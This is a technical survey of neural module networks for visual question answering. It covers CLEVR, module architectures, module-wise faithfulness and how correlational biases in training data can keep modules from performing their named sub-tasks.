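# Do the modules of neural module networks perform their intended sub-tasks when the training data is biased?

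## How a neural module network answers a question about an image

A neural module network (NMN) is a machine-learning model that answers questions about images. For each question, it builds a separate neural network from a shared set of small trainable networks called modules. Each module is named after the one step, or sub-task, that its designer intends it to perform, such as "find cubes" or "compare two counts". *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design, and several groups later reworked it.

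A module may not perform the sub-task it is named for, because training usually checks only whether the final answer is right. If most cubes in the training images are red, a module named for finding red things can respond to cubes instead, and most answers will still be right. A statistical link like this one between color and shape, which is present in the training data but not required by the task, is a correlational bias. Since about 2018, researchers have been measuring the extent to which modules perform their intended sub-tasks and how such biases affect them.

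### Visual question answering and CLEVR

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question and returns a short answer, usually picked from a fixed list. Early models were good at guessing. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) gives the example "What covers the ground?" People tend to ask this about pictures with snow, so a model that ignores the picture can still do well by answering "snow".

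To address this, they built CLEVR, a synthetic dataset whose name alludes to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its observers. CLEVR has 100,000 rendered scenes, each with three to ten objects, and about a million generated questions. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder in one of two sizes, two materials and eight colours. The generator discards some questions so that the answers within each family of similar questions are roughly balanced, which makes guessing much less effective.

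Each question also comes with a program, a chain or tree of elementary functions that computes the right answer from a description of the scene. For "How many red things are there?" the program takes all the objects, keeps the red ones and counts them. These programs made CLEVR well suited to testing NMNs, because a researcher can either train a model to predict the program or give it the correct one, called the gold program. When the model is given the gold program, any remaining errors cannot come from a wrong program.

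A correct answer on CLEVR doesn't prove that the model performed every step correctly. Suppose the question is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" and both cubes in the scene are brown. A model can answer correctly without finding the cylinder. Johnson and colleagues pruned each question's program to the shortest version that still gave the correct answer for the image. On questions about an object's attributes, the accuracy of the models they tested fell as this effective length grew, but showed no such dependence on the full length. So the models probably skipped many of the steps in questions they answered correctly.

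### From words to layout to answer

Take the question "Are all the cubes red?" CLEVR has no function for "all", but two counts do the job: the answer is yes exactly when the number of red cubes equals the number of cubes. With the modules of Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, one can write this as

```
eq_count( find[cube], filter[red]( find[cube] ) )
```

The layout, which many papers also call the program, is the choice of modules and the connections between them. The words in square brackets belong to the parametrization, which is how words of the question set each module's behaviour. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) separates the two because a model can get either one wrong while getting the other right. For example, it may connect the modules correctly but feed "cube" to the module that needed "red".

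Before any module runs, an image encoder turns the picture into features. In Hu and colleagues' model, the encoder is a convolutional network pretrained on ordinary photographs. It reduces a CLEVR image to a grid of 15 by 10 cells. Each cell holds 512 numbers that describe that part of the image and two that give its position. The modules work on this grid and have no access to the pixels.

The `find` module combines the grid $x$ with a vector $t$ for the word it has received:

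$$a = \mathrm{conv}_2\big(\mathrm{conv}_1(x)\odot W t\big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies element by element, so the word strengthens some image features and weakens others. The last convolution then adds up the scaled features in each cell to give one number. The result $a$ is an attention map, a heat map of 150 numbers over the picture.

In a scene with two red cubes, one blue cube and a red sphere, `find[cube]` should give high values at the three cubes. `filter[red]` runs `find` again with the word "red", which should give high values at the two red cubes and the sphere, and then takes the smaller of the two maps' values at every cell. This removes the sphere, which has low values on the cube map, and the blue cube, which has low values on the red map. `eq_count` receives the map of the three cubes and the map of the two red cubes, and produces a score for every possible answer, of which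 "no" should be the highest. Only the step of taking the smaller value is fixed in advance, so training has to produce the correct maps and scores.

Even a well-trained module may be unable to perform the operation it is named for. `eq_count` computes a weighted sum of the values in its two maps, plus each map's maximum and minimum. A weighted sum can show that one total exceeds another, but generally not that two totals are equal. This limitation matters for "Are there as many cubes as spheres?", if the incoming maps really mark cubes and spheres, but not for "Are all the cubes red?", because the red cubes never outnumber the cubes. Hu and colleagues' best model scored 73.8% on CLEVR's questions about equal numbers, against 89.7% for "less" and 87.7% for "more", which is consistent with the formula.

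`eq_count` outputs answer scores directly. Other NMNs put a separate classifier after the last module, so *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix, 2021) describes the whole model as three stages: image encoder, intermediate modules and classifier. All three matter later in this report because a module can only be as selective as the features it receives.

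### How one answer trains every module

Nobody gives `find[red]` a picture with the red things marked. The usual arrangement is end-task supervision, in which the training signal is a single loss $L$ that is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. The modules get their share of this signal through the chain rule. Write $c$ for the cube map, $r$ for the red map and $b=\min(c,r)$ for the map of red cubes. If $\theta$ stands for the weights of `find`, then

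$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}=\Big(\frac{\partial L}{\partial c}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}\frac{\partial b}{\partial c}\Big)\frac{\partial c}{\partial \theta}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}\frac{\partial b}{\partial r}\frac{\partial r}{\partial \theta}$$

Every factor is a derivative of one module's output with respect to its input or weights, so the error in the answer propagates back through `eq_count`, the minimum, and both uses of `find`. No term compares $r$ with the actual positions of red things, so any set of maps that leads to the right answers satisfies the training objective.

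Because $b$ is the minimum of the two maps, it equals $c$ at any cell where the red map is higher than the cube map, and $\partial b/\partial r$ is zero there. This happens at the red sphere in the example, so the sphere contributes nothing to the training of `find[red]` on this question, and only places that already look like cubes contribute.

The designers relied on sharing weights across questions to make up for this. The same `find` weights are used for thousands of other questions, so a `find[red]` that responded to cubes would cause errors on a question about red spheres. Andreas and colleagues (2015) expected the combination of image-answer pairs and shared weights to move each module towards its intended role. They also stated that names such as `cat` or `and` are "a notational convenience" and do not fix a module's behaviour. Hu and colleagues likewise chose names by "potential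 functionality" and did not restrict what a module does during training.

### What designers built by hand and what they left to training

In the 2015 model, a standard grammatical parser analysed the question, and fixed, hand-written rules turned the parse into a tree of modules. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", the tree had `attend[red]` and `attend[circle]` at its leaves. `re-attend[above]` shifted the circle's heat map upwards, `combine[and]` intersected the result with the map for red, and `measure[is]` gave the answer. The designers chose an architecture for each module type, but the model learned all the weights in training, even those of `combine[and]`.

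The model also had an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the question word by word and makes its own prediction, which the model averaged with that of the modules. Andreas and colleagues included the LSTM partly to handle grammar and partly to supply prior knowledge, such as that "brown" is a reasonable guess for the colour of a bear when the image is poor. On the VQA benchmark, which uses real photographs, the modules alone scored 42.7%, an LSTM that used only the question scored 48.8%, and the combined model scored 54.8%. A good part of the combined model's performance therefore came from the kind of regularity that CLEVR's designers tried to remove.

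A year later, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues let the model choose among several layouts that the parser proposed (*Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, 2016). They trained this choice with REINFORCE, because gradients cannot pass through a discrete choice. REINFORCE is a reinforcement learning method that samples layouts and makes those that lead to good answers more probable.

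Hu and colleagues' End-to-End Module Networks dropped the parser at test time. Instead, a recurrent network reads the question and predicts the layout one module at a time. It also learns a soft weighting over the question's words that parametrizes each module. Training first imitates layouts derived from CLEVR's programs, then uses reinforcement learning. Soft weighting lets a module take in extra words. In one example, a `find` module took in "right" along with "metallic red thing". Hu and colleagues suggest that `find` could concentrate on the left half of the image, since the next module would look to the right of whatever it picked out. This may well help the network answer the question, but `find` would then be doing more than finding red metal things.

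The same year, *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) also removed the hand-designed module types. A program generator translates the question into a program, and an execution engine assembles the matching modules, which all have the same generic architecture (a small block of convolutions) and differ only in their weights. The modules pass each other a feature tensor of 128 channels on a 14 by 14 grid, which holds about 25,000 numbers, compared with 196 for an attention map on that grid. Using the larger tensor raised accuracy a great deal. It also lets a module pass on an object's shape, size and material even when its sub-task concerns only colour, and a person cannot read the tensor as a heat map. For that reason, *Transparency by Design* (2018) went back to attention maps.

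All these models depend on layout supervision to work well on CLEVR. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) mostly removes this dependence with Stack-NMN, which makes the layout soft. At every time step, Stack-NMN runs all the modules and averages their results, using weights that a controller computes from the question. Modules take their input maps from the top of a memory stack and put their output back there. Averaging is differentiable, so gradients reach the controller and training doesn't need REINFORCE. After training, even without layout supervision, a step puts on average over 98% of the weight on one module.

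| Model | Layout | Modules | Passed between modules | CLEVR accuracy with layout supervision | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original NMN (2015) | parser and rules | hand-designed types | attention map | 72.1% (correct layouts supplied) | – |
| End-to-End Module Networks (2017) | learned | hand-designed types | attention map | 83.7% | 69.0% |
| Program generator and execution engine (2017) | learned | one generic design | feature tensor | 96.9% | does not converge |
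| Stack-NMN (2018) | learned, soft | hand-designed types | attention map | 96.5% | 93.0% |

Layout supervision here specifies which modules to use and in what order, but not what each module should output, so even the models in the fifth column learned their sub-tasks from answers alone.

### FiLM and MAC, two models without modules

Researchers usually compare NMNs with two models that have no modules and need no programs. One is *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017), which processes every image with the same convolutional network and uses the question to adjust the network's feature maps. A recurrent network reads the question and computes a scale $\gamma_c$ and a shift $\beta_c$ for each feature map $F_c$ at several depths, and the model replaces $F_c$ with $\gamma_c F_c+\beta_c$. This can amplify a feature, suppress it or reverse its sign. FiLM reached 97.7% accuracy on CLEVR.

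The MAC network, from Hudson and Manning's *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (2018), also works in steps, but every step uses a cell of the same design. In each cell, a control unit weights some of the question's words, a read unit uses the result to gather information from parts of the image, and a write unit merges that information into a running memory. MAC reached 98.9% accuracy. Hudson and Manning argued that a fixed inventory of specialised modules makes a model rigid and harms its generalization.

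### Why build modules at all

By 2018, then, accuracy on CLEVR gave little reason to prefer modules. Their designers had two other reasons.

One expected benefit of modules was reuse. Someone who knows what "red" means and what a sphere is can recognize a red sphere without having seen one, and a model with a separate module for each should be able to do the same by connecting them. Answering correctly on new combinations of elements that each occurred in training is called systematic generalization. Andreas and colleagues had some early evidence for a related ability. They trained a model on SHAPES, a small synthetic dataset of coloured shapes, without any of the questions that needed six modules, and it still answered 89.7% of such questions correctly.

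The other reason was readability. If each module's output is a heat map, a person can follow the steps and see where an answer went wrong. In their Stack-NMN paper, Hu and colleagues showed human evaluators the attention maps and highlighted words for every step and asked them to rate how clear the reasoning was, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). Stack-NMN averaged 3.47 with layout supervision and 3.33 without it, while MAC averaged 2.46.

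Hu and colleagues then hid the model's answers and asked the evaluators to judge from the same pictures whether each answer was right. Half of the answers were right. Evaluators were correct 54.5% of the time with the version that had the clearest steps, 56.5% with MAC and 62.5% with the Stack-NMN that had no layout supervision. Only the last model's 95% confidence interval excluded chance. The intervals overlap, so the ranking is uncertain, but a high clarity rating evidently does not mean that people understand how the model gets its answers. Hu and colleagues suspected that the supervised model produced intuitive layouts by imitation while solving the problem in some other way.

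Reuse and readability both depend on each module performing the sub-task it is named for. If `find[red]` responds to cubes instead of red objects, it will miss red spheres and its heat map will mislead readers. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues named this property module-wise faithfulness in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), and observed that earlier work had "implicitly assumed" it. *ViperGPT* (2023) avoids joint training, partly because joint training does not ensure faithfulness, and instead uses generated Python code to call separately pretrained vision models.

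The early papers gave only weak evidence that modules perform their intended sub-tasks. Johnson and colleagues showed that swapping one module for another, such as purple for blue or left for right, changed both the answer and the image regions that influenced it. They concluded that the modules "do in fact perform their intended functions". The swap shows that a module affects the result, but it does not compare the module's output with a correct one. The images also came from the same distribution as the training set, so a module that relied on a correlation would look just as good. After a test with unfamiliar pairings of shape and colour, they also remark that a model which never sees a red cube has no incentive to learn that "red" refers to colour and not to shape.

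## What it means for a module to perform its sub-task

The claim that `find[red]` performs its sub-task can mean that the module has its own weights, that it responds only to colour, that its heat maps are correct, or that it still works in new kinds of question. In ordinary software these properties usually occur together, because a programmer writes each function separately and to a specification. A trained module can have some of them without the others, so an experiment that establishes one provides little evidence by itself about the rest.

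### Four properties

Separate weights make a network structurally modular. You can check this from the network's design without running it. Among NMNs, Hu and colleagues' `find` uses the same weights for every word, whereas Johnson and colleagues' execution engine has separate weights for "red" and "blue".

Specialization means that a module's output depends only on the information its sub-task needs, written $s(x)$ for an image $x$. For `find[red]`, $s(x)$ is the set of red locations in $x$. A module $m$ is specialized if $m(x)=m(x')$ whenever $s(x)=s(x')$. For example, changing a blue cube into a blue sphere should not change the output of `find[red]`.

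A module's intermediate outputs are correct if $m(x)=f(x)$, where $f$ is the function the module is named after. Subramanian and colleagues call this module-wise faithfulness. If $m(x)$ equaled $f(x)$ exactly on every possible image, the module would also be specialized, since $f(x)$ depends only on $s(x)$. But researchers can check only a sample of images, and they often round the outputs to yes or no first, so a module can pass the check without being specialized.

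A module is reusable if it still performs its sub-task when a layout uses it in a combination of modules, words or objects that never occurred in training.

Definitions of modularity often combine these properties. *Modular Deep Learning*, a survey by Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023), includes structure, specialization and reuse by defining modularity as a match between strongly interconnected components and the functions they perform, where each module has one purpose and the system reuses it consistently for that purpose. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, by Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), distinguishes structural decomposition, which divides a network by its architecture, from semantic decomposition, which preserves what the network does. Lee, Seong and colleagues also note that software components have interfaces and behavioural contracts, while the parts of a neural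 network usually have neither.

### Cases where the properties come apart

For the sentence "There are two black dogs", the program is `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`. If `find[dogs]` returns only the black dogs, `filter[black]` has nothing to remove and the count is still right. Subramanian and colleagues show a similar case in an NMN that classifies sentences about pairs of photographs as true or false. For "All the dogs are black", `find[dogs]` missed a dog because it was already filtering for black, yet the model correctly answered "false". With exact counting, the numbers of dogs and black dogs found would have been equal, and the answer would have been "true". A later part of the network presumably compensated for the error.

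The module can do this even though its parameter is only the word "dogs". In that model, a language encoder mixes information across the sentence before any module runs, so the vector for "dogs" can also carry "black". Alternatively, if nearly all the dogs in the training data were black, the module may have learned to look for black dogs regardless of the sentence. Both explanations predict the same heat map on this image. But if the sentence is "There are two dogs", a module that picks up "black" from the sentence will return every dog, while one that learned the bias will still miss the white ones.

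Suppose that `find` gives low values at the objects it should mark and high values everywhere else, and that `count` subtracts the sum of the map from the number of cells. Every count is right because `count` corrects for the inverted map. An annotator would reject every map, even though `find` depends on exactly the information it should.

Whether such a code survives training depends on what else uses the maps. Hu and colleagues' `filter` always takes the smaller of two maps' values. With inverted maps for cubes and red things it gives

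$$\min(1-c,\,1-r)=1-\max(c,r),$$

so `count` would return the number of things that are red or cubes. In the scene from the previous section, with two red cubes, a blue cube and a red sphere, "How many red cubes are there?" would get the answer 4 instead of 2. Training on such questions therefore works against the code. In a model whose modules are all learned and pass each other large feature tensors, the architecture does nothing to exclude it.

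Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules, have studied the same problem as "reasoning shortcuts". *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that learns to read two digits from their sum alone. It may use the outputs named for the left digit to represent the right one, and vice versa, since the sum stays the same. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such swaps to symmetries in the rules. In these systems the rules are fixed, so the network can learn only codes that are compatible with them. An NMN trains the later modules together with the earlier ones, which allows more codes.

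A code can also hide inside correct outputs. Suppose `find[red]` gives 0.9 at red cubes and 0.7 at red spheres. Every red object passes a threshold of 0.5, so the map looks right, but the next module can read the shape off the decimals. This is a familiar problem in concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts with human names and then predict a label from those concepts. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because that helps it to predict the label "male". *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage by

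$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The predicted concept $\hat C_i$ reveals more about the label $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does.

The hardest case is a `find[red]` module that detects cars. Suppose every car in the training images is red and nothing else is red. The module's heat maps are then correct on every training image, even before rounding, and so are the answers. But the module will be wrong on a red sphere or a blue car.

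| Module | Specialized? | Correct outputs on training images? | Reusable in new combinations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find[dogs]` that returns only black dogs | no | no | no, fails on "Are all the dogs black?" |
| `find` with an inverted map | yes | no | only with modules that use the same code |
| `find[red]` with shape in the decimals | no | yes, after rounding | depends on how later modules use the shape |
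| `find[red]` that detects cars | no | yes | no |

All four modules can give right answers throughout training, and all four can have weights of their own.

### Right on the training images, wrong elsewhere

Whether the car detector performs the sub-task "find red things" is partly a matter of definition, but researchers who answer differently will count different experiments as evidence.

One can argue that the module does perform its sub-task. On the training images, "red" and "car" pick out the same places, so both descriptions fit the module equally well, and more images of the same kind would not favour either. The heat map for such an image correctly shows where the red things are. Requiring the module to be correct on all possible images is also too strict, because any real colour detector fails under some lighting. If a system will only ever receive images like those it trained on,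 the difference between the two descriptions has no practical effect.

The argument against is that the name `find[red]` also applies to images outside the training set. It implies that the module would mark a red sphere and ignore a blue car, but this one would do neither. Marconato and colleagues show why this matters using the example of a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians or red lights. The rule treats the two concepts alike, so the system can learn a `red_light` concept that also fires for pedestrians and still stop whenever it should. If someone then adds an emergency rule that lets the car proceed when no pedestrian is on the street, a system that registers people as red lights may drive on with people in the road. Formal verification also becomes less useful, because a proof that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is active offers little protection if `pedestrian`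 stays inactive in front of a person.

The two answers differ over which images the module has to be right about. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) formally defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that reaches the maximum likelihood on the training set but does not match the true concepts. This definition has the same ambiguity, because the car detector counts as a shortcut only if its concepts are also compared with the true ones on images unlike the training images.

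For NMNs, the wider range seems better. CLEVR's function for keeping red objects applies to any scene, whatever shapes the red objects have, and the designers wanted modules that could be reused in new combinations. By that standard, the car detector does not perform its sub-task, though nothing in its training penalized it. Reporting that a module is correct on the training distribution is still useful, as long as the report names the distribution.

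### What each kind of test can miss

The most direct check is to compare a module's outputs with human annotations. This catches the module that returns only black dogs. It also rejects the inverted map, which may or may not be what the researcher wants. The check accepts the map that encodes shape in its decimals if the score rounds the values, and it accepts the car detector whenever the test images share the training bias. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* uses a separate score that can detect leakage. The score compares how well the learned concepts and the true concepts predict the label, starting with the concepts least correlated with the label. If the learned concepts predict it better, they carry extra information.

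Annotation also needs an output that a person can read. For models that pass feature tensors between modules, researchers have used gradients to visualise where an intermediate module attends. *Transparency by Design* shows that these visualisations can be misleading because they also reflect later modules. In its example, a module attends to a brown cylinder, and replacing a later module that identifies colour with one that identifies size changes the visualisation for the earlier module.

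Testing the whole network on new combinations does not require readable outputs and would catch the car detector. But an error in the final answer does not show which module caused it, or whether any module did, since Bahdanau and colleagues found that the same modules generalize differently depending on how the layout connects them. The network can also answer correctly when modules fail, because two modules' errors can cancel.

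Removing a module and checking which questions the network then gets wrong shows that the network needs the module, but not what the module computes. Removing the car detector would cause errors on questions about red things, just as removing a true colour detector would. Neuroscientists prefer a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second part does the reverse. But Béna and Goodman note in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* that experiments that damage one part at a time can be insufficient or biased evidence of causes, even when researchers use them to establish a double dissociation.

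Researchers can also replace a module's output instead of removing it. In an interchange intervention, which *Look Before You Leap* (2023) describes for language models, they run the network on one input but set one internal value to what it was on another input. For example, suppose one image has three cubes and another has one. If the network answers "How many cubes are there?" about the first image using the cube map from the second, its answer should change from three to one. Researchers can then check whether an explicit model of the intended computation changes in the same way. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small example in which changing one hidden value from −0.34 to 1.34 raises a network's output from −1.2, which stands for "false", to 0.48, which stands for "true". The output of the intended logical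 model also changes from false to true when its matching variable becomes true.

This test shows that later modules use the map in the expected way. The inverted map passes because `count` decodes it equally well whichever image it came from. The car detector also passes if both images come from the biased distribution.

Moving a module into a different network would expose private codes, since the modules around it would not use them. *Network Transplanting* (2018) did this with image networks that are not NMNs, connecting modules for four other mammals to a segmentation module trained on dogs. Johnson and colleagues swapped one colour module for another, but only within one network. No published study seems to have transplanted modules, or intervened on their outputs, in an NMN trained on deliberately biased data. One could train one NMN on biased images and another on balanced images,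 exchange their `find[red]` modules and see whether the errors move with the module. The experiment would need a control in which two networks trained on balanced images exchange modules, because separately trained networks may use different codes even without bias.

Counterfactual inputs are the best test for the car detector. A researcher renders the same scene twice, once with a red car and once with a blue one, and checks whether the red map changes. This requires control over the images, which researchers have with CLEVR's renderer but not with photographs. The test also reveals only dependencies on features the researcher chose to vary. If the map doesn't change, the cause may be an image encoder that didn't pass on the colour. Lee and colleagues apply a related idea to whole classifiers. They compare networks on inputs near the decision boundary, where a small change flips the predicted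 class, because two networks with similar test accuracy can behave differently there.

### How specialization behaves in simpler networks

Researchers have also tried to quantify specialization, mostly in networks simpler than NMNs and on tasks whose component functions they know exactly.

Béna and Goodman asked whether structural modularity is enough to produce specialization. Their network has two recurrent modules, and in the basic version each module sees one handwritten digit. The network must report the first digit if the sum of the two is odd and the second if it is even, and a further output reports the other digit. Each module could do its share by recognizing its own digit and telling the other only whether that digit is odd or even. Béna and Goodman varied $p$, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that exist, which determines a standard measure of structural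 modularity:

$$Q=\frac12\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

$Q$ is 0 when every neuron connects to every other and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the connections between modules disappear.

They measured specialization by training a new classifier to read each digit from a module's output, by silencing a module to see which digit the network could no longer recognize, and by checking how similar a module's internal states were across inputs that shared a digit. Each measure equals 1 if the two modules deal exclusively with different digits. All three gave similar results. Specialization was weak even above $Q=0.4$, a level that people would normally call very modular, and rose sharply only near the maximum. By the formula, $Q=0.4$ corresponds to $p\approx0.11$. With 25 neurons per module, that is about 69 of 625 possible connections in each direction, although the task requires the modules to communicate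 only one bit.

They then varied the correlation between the two digits by changing how often they were the same. High correlation prevented specialization, since one digit could largely be predicted from the other. Of the studies described here, this comes closest to correlational bias in an NMN. Part of the effect may come from the measure, because if the test digits are also correlated, a classifier can guess one digit from a module that has processed only the other. A narrow bottleneck before the output increased specialization. Giving both modules the same input reduced it, and most NMNs resemble this case because all their modules work on the same image features.

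In Béna and Goodman's network, both modules are always active. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, studied networks that also have to choose which module to use. Their data follow a known set of $R$ rules. In the simplest version an example consists of two random inputs and a rule label $c$, and the target is

$$y=\alpha_c x_1+\beta_c x_2,$$

with different coefficients for each rule. The modular networks have $R$ modules and add up their outputs, weighted by activation probabilities $p_m$. In the model called Modular, these probabilities depend on the inputs and the rule label. In Modular-op they depend on the rule label alone. GT-Modular, the oracle, has no choice to learn, because each rule always activates its own module. A single large network called Monolithic serves as the baseline.

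Two of the scores measure collapse, the underuse of modules. One averages it over all modules, and the other looks at the least used module:

$$C_W=1-R\,\min_m p(m)$$

Three more measure specialization, with 0 as the best value. Alignment is the distance between the table of activation probabilities $p(m\mid r)$ and the nearest table that gives every rule a module of its own. Adaptation measures whether the use of the modules follows when some rules become rarer and others more common. Inverse mutual information is

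$$S_{\mathrm{IMI}}=1-\frac{I(m;r)}{\log R},$$

where $I(m;r)$ is the mutual information between the active module $m$ and the rule $r$.

The two kinds of score measure different failures. Suppose there are four equally common rules and four modules. One module is never active, another handles two rules, and the other two handle one each. Then $C_W=1$, the worst value, but knowing which module is active still provides 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify the rule, so $S_{\mathrm{IMI}}=0.25$. If the network chose modules at random, $C_W$ would be 0 and $S_{\mathrm{IMI}}$ would be 1.

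Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on 2 to 32 rules. GT-Modular won most comparisons, and its advantage was largest with many rules. Modular usually beat Monolithic, but often only slightly, and Monolithic was sometimes better when there were few rules. Collapse and poor specialization both worsened as the number of rules rose. Modular-op did somewhat better than Modular but stayed far from the oracle, even though its choice of module could depend only on the rule label. Limited data cannot explain this, because every training step used new examples.

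The result bears on NMNs that learn their layouts. Stack-NMN's controller, like Modular-op, chooses modules without using the image. It nearly always selects a single module per step, but collapse can still occur when the choice is this sharp. An NMN with a gold program is like GT-Modular and would score perfectly on all these measures even if its `find[red]` detected cars, because the scores measure which module runs, not what it computes. GT-Modular also has more direct supervision than an NMN. In the simplest task, the active module's output is the answer, so every module is trained directly on what it should produce, whereas most modules in an NMN only pass a map to the next one.

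Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules in ordinary networks that nobody had divided in advance. They distinguish two properties. $P_{\text{specialize}}$ holds if a network uses different weights for very different functions, and $P_{\text{reuse}}$ holds if it uses the same weights whenever it performs the same function. To find the weights behind a function, they freeze a trained network and learn a mask that keeps or removes each weight:

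$$w_i'=w_i\,b_i,\qquad b_i=\mathbb{1}[s_i>0.5],\qquad s_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{l_i-\log(\log U_1/\log U_2)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $l_i$ is the number that training adjusts, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\tau$ is a temperature. For example, training the mask on addition problems, with a penalty for keeping weights, leaves the part of the network needed for addition.

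One network learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, depending on an extra input. The masks for the two operations overlapped much less in the middle layers than in the input and output layers, which indicates some specialization. When a feedforward network kept only the weights for one operation, it tended to perform that operation even when the input specified the other.

The test of reuse gave a clearer and less favourable result. A network received two pairs of numbers through separate inputs and had to add each pair, which it could have done with a single adder. With the mask for the first pair, accuracy was 100% on that pair and 1%, or chance, on the second. Csordás and colleagues then inverted the mask, removing all the weights needed for the first pair. The feedforward network still scored 94% on the second pair, and an LSTM scored 100%. The networks had therefore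 learned addition twice, with separate weights for each pair. Mask inversion can only reveal functions that share no weights.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks have difficulty routing data from different places to the same weights in the same format. An NMN's layout does part of this routing by design, so the NMN reuses weights without having to learn to. Training still determines the data's format and the function that the reused weights compute.

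They also examined SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice" that a network translates into actions. They trained the network to solve the full problem, with all kinds of combinations, and then learned a mask on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself. Accuracy on commands that combined "jump" with other words fell sharply, and the mask had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the jump action. The penalty may have caused some of the drop, because it favours the smallest subnetwork that handles the subset. Still, a network can evidently translate every combination correctly while keeping separate weights for particular ones. Good accuracy on combinations that occurred in training is therefore no evidence of reusability.

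Csordás and colleagues removed the weights needed only for the class "airplane" from an image classifier. The network then tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, which they point out share a blue background with airplanes. The network's remaining response to airplanes apparently relied in part on the sky behind them.

These methods look for functions in individual weights or in designated modules. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that this can miss a real separation. They transform the vector $h$ of a layer's activity into $z=Qh$, where $Q$ is a matrix unrelated to the score above, and divide $z$ into one block for each of two functions and a remainder. If this separates the functions when $Q$ may only reorder the neurons, each function has its own neurons, which they call unit-level modularity. If $Q$ may also rotate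 the space, they call it orthogonal modularity. Linear modularity allows any invertible linear map that keeps the distortion of the space within a bound.

They applied this to recurrent networks that had learned eleven cognitive tasks, and compared the task of responding away from a stimulus with that of judging which of two stimuli is stronger. They set one block to zero at every time step, measured the effect on both tasks and scored the strength of the double dissociation. For pretrained image models such as Swin-Base, they tested whether images close together in the "style" block share an artistic style, and whether those close together in the "content" block show the same scene. A ratio of 1 means the intended block does no better than the other.

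| Network and score | Individual neurons | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, softplus activation: double dissociation | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Recurrent, tanh activation: double dissociation | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Swin-Base: style ratio | 1.1 | 7.2 | 16.1 |
| Swin-Base: content ratio | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.3 |

In the tanh network, no set of neurons belongs to one task, yet the tasks depend on separable parts of the activity. Functions can therefore be separate without separate weights or neurons, and Béna and Goodman's networks showed that structural separation does not guarantee separate functions. In NMNs that pass feature tensors, checking the channels one at a time could miss a clean division between colour and shape. A flexible transformation might in principle create a separation that the network itself does not use. Saha and colleagues ran control experiments to guard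 against this, and the recurrent networks' loss of accuracy is direct evidence that they use the separation. But the image results rest on similarity alone, and the style block worked poorly in the ResNet family, which supplies the image features for the NMN in *Transparency by Design*.

To learn the two blocks in image models, Saha and colleagues needed pairs of images that match in one respect and differ in the other, such as the same scene in two styles. Separating "red" from "car" this way would require red things that are not cars and cars that are not red, which the biased training set does not contain.

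## Why correlations in the training data leave a module's behaviour open

If every red thing in the training set is a car, no training example penalizes `find[red]` for responding to cars. Other correlations also leave some wrong behaviours unpenalized. The source of the correlation, whether the images, the questions or the answers, determines which modules can go wrong and whether they do so on familiar objects or only on new ones.

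### Which correlations can mislead which modules

Attributes of the same object are often correlated. If most cubes are red, for example, `find[red]` can rely on shape, `find[cube]` can rely on colour, and a module that names an object's colour can output "red" whenever it detects a cube. CLEVR-CoGenT, a variant of CLEVR, has such a correlation by design because its training images restrict the colours of cubes and cylinders.

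Some objects also tend to appear together. In photographs, a tennis racket usually appears with a player and a court, so `find[racket]` can mark the court and still lead to the right answer about the sport. Modules for spatial relations have the same problem. If cups nearly always stand on tables, a module that should find what is under the cup can mark the table without using the cup's position.

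Word pairings in the questions can keep modules from learning their intended sub-tasks even when the images are balanced. If "red" only occurs in "red cube", `find[red]` and `find[cube]` always run together, and only their combined result affects the answer, so one could mark red cubes while the other marks everything. SQOOP, a dataset by Bahdanau and colleagues, deliberately restricts which words are paired in its training questions.

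Programs in the training data can also repeat the same layouts. A module that always appears in the same position only has to work with the modules usually next to it. For example, the inverted maps described earlier can persist through training if `count` always receives its map directly from `find` and never through a `filter`.

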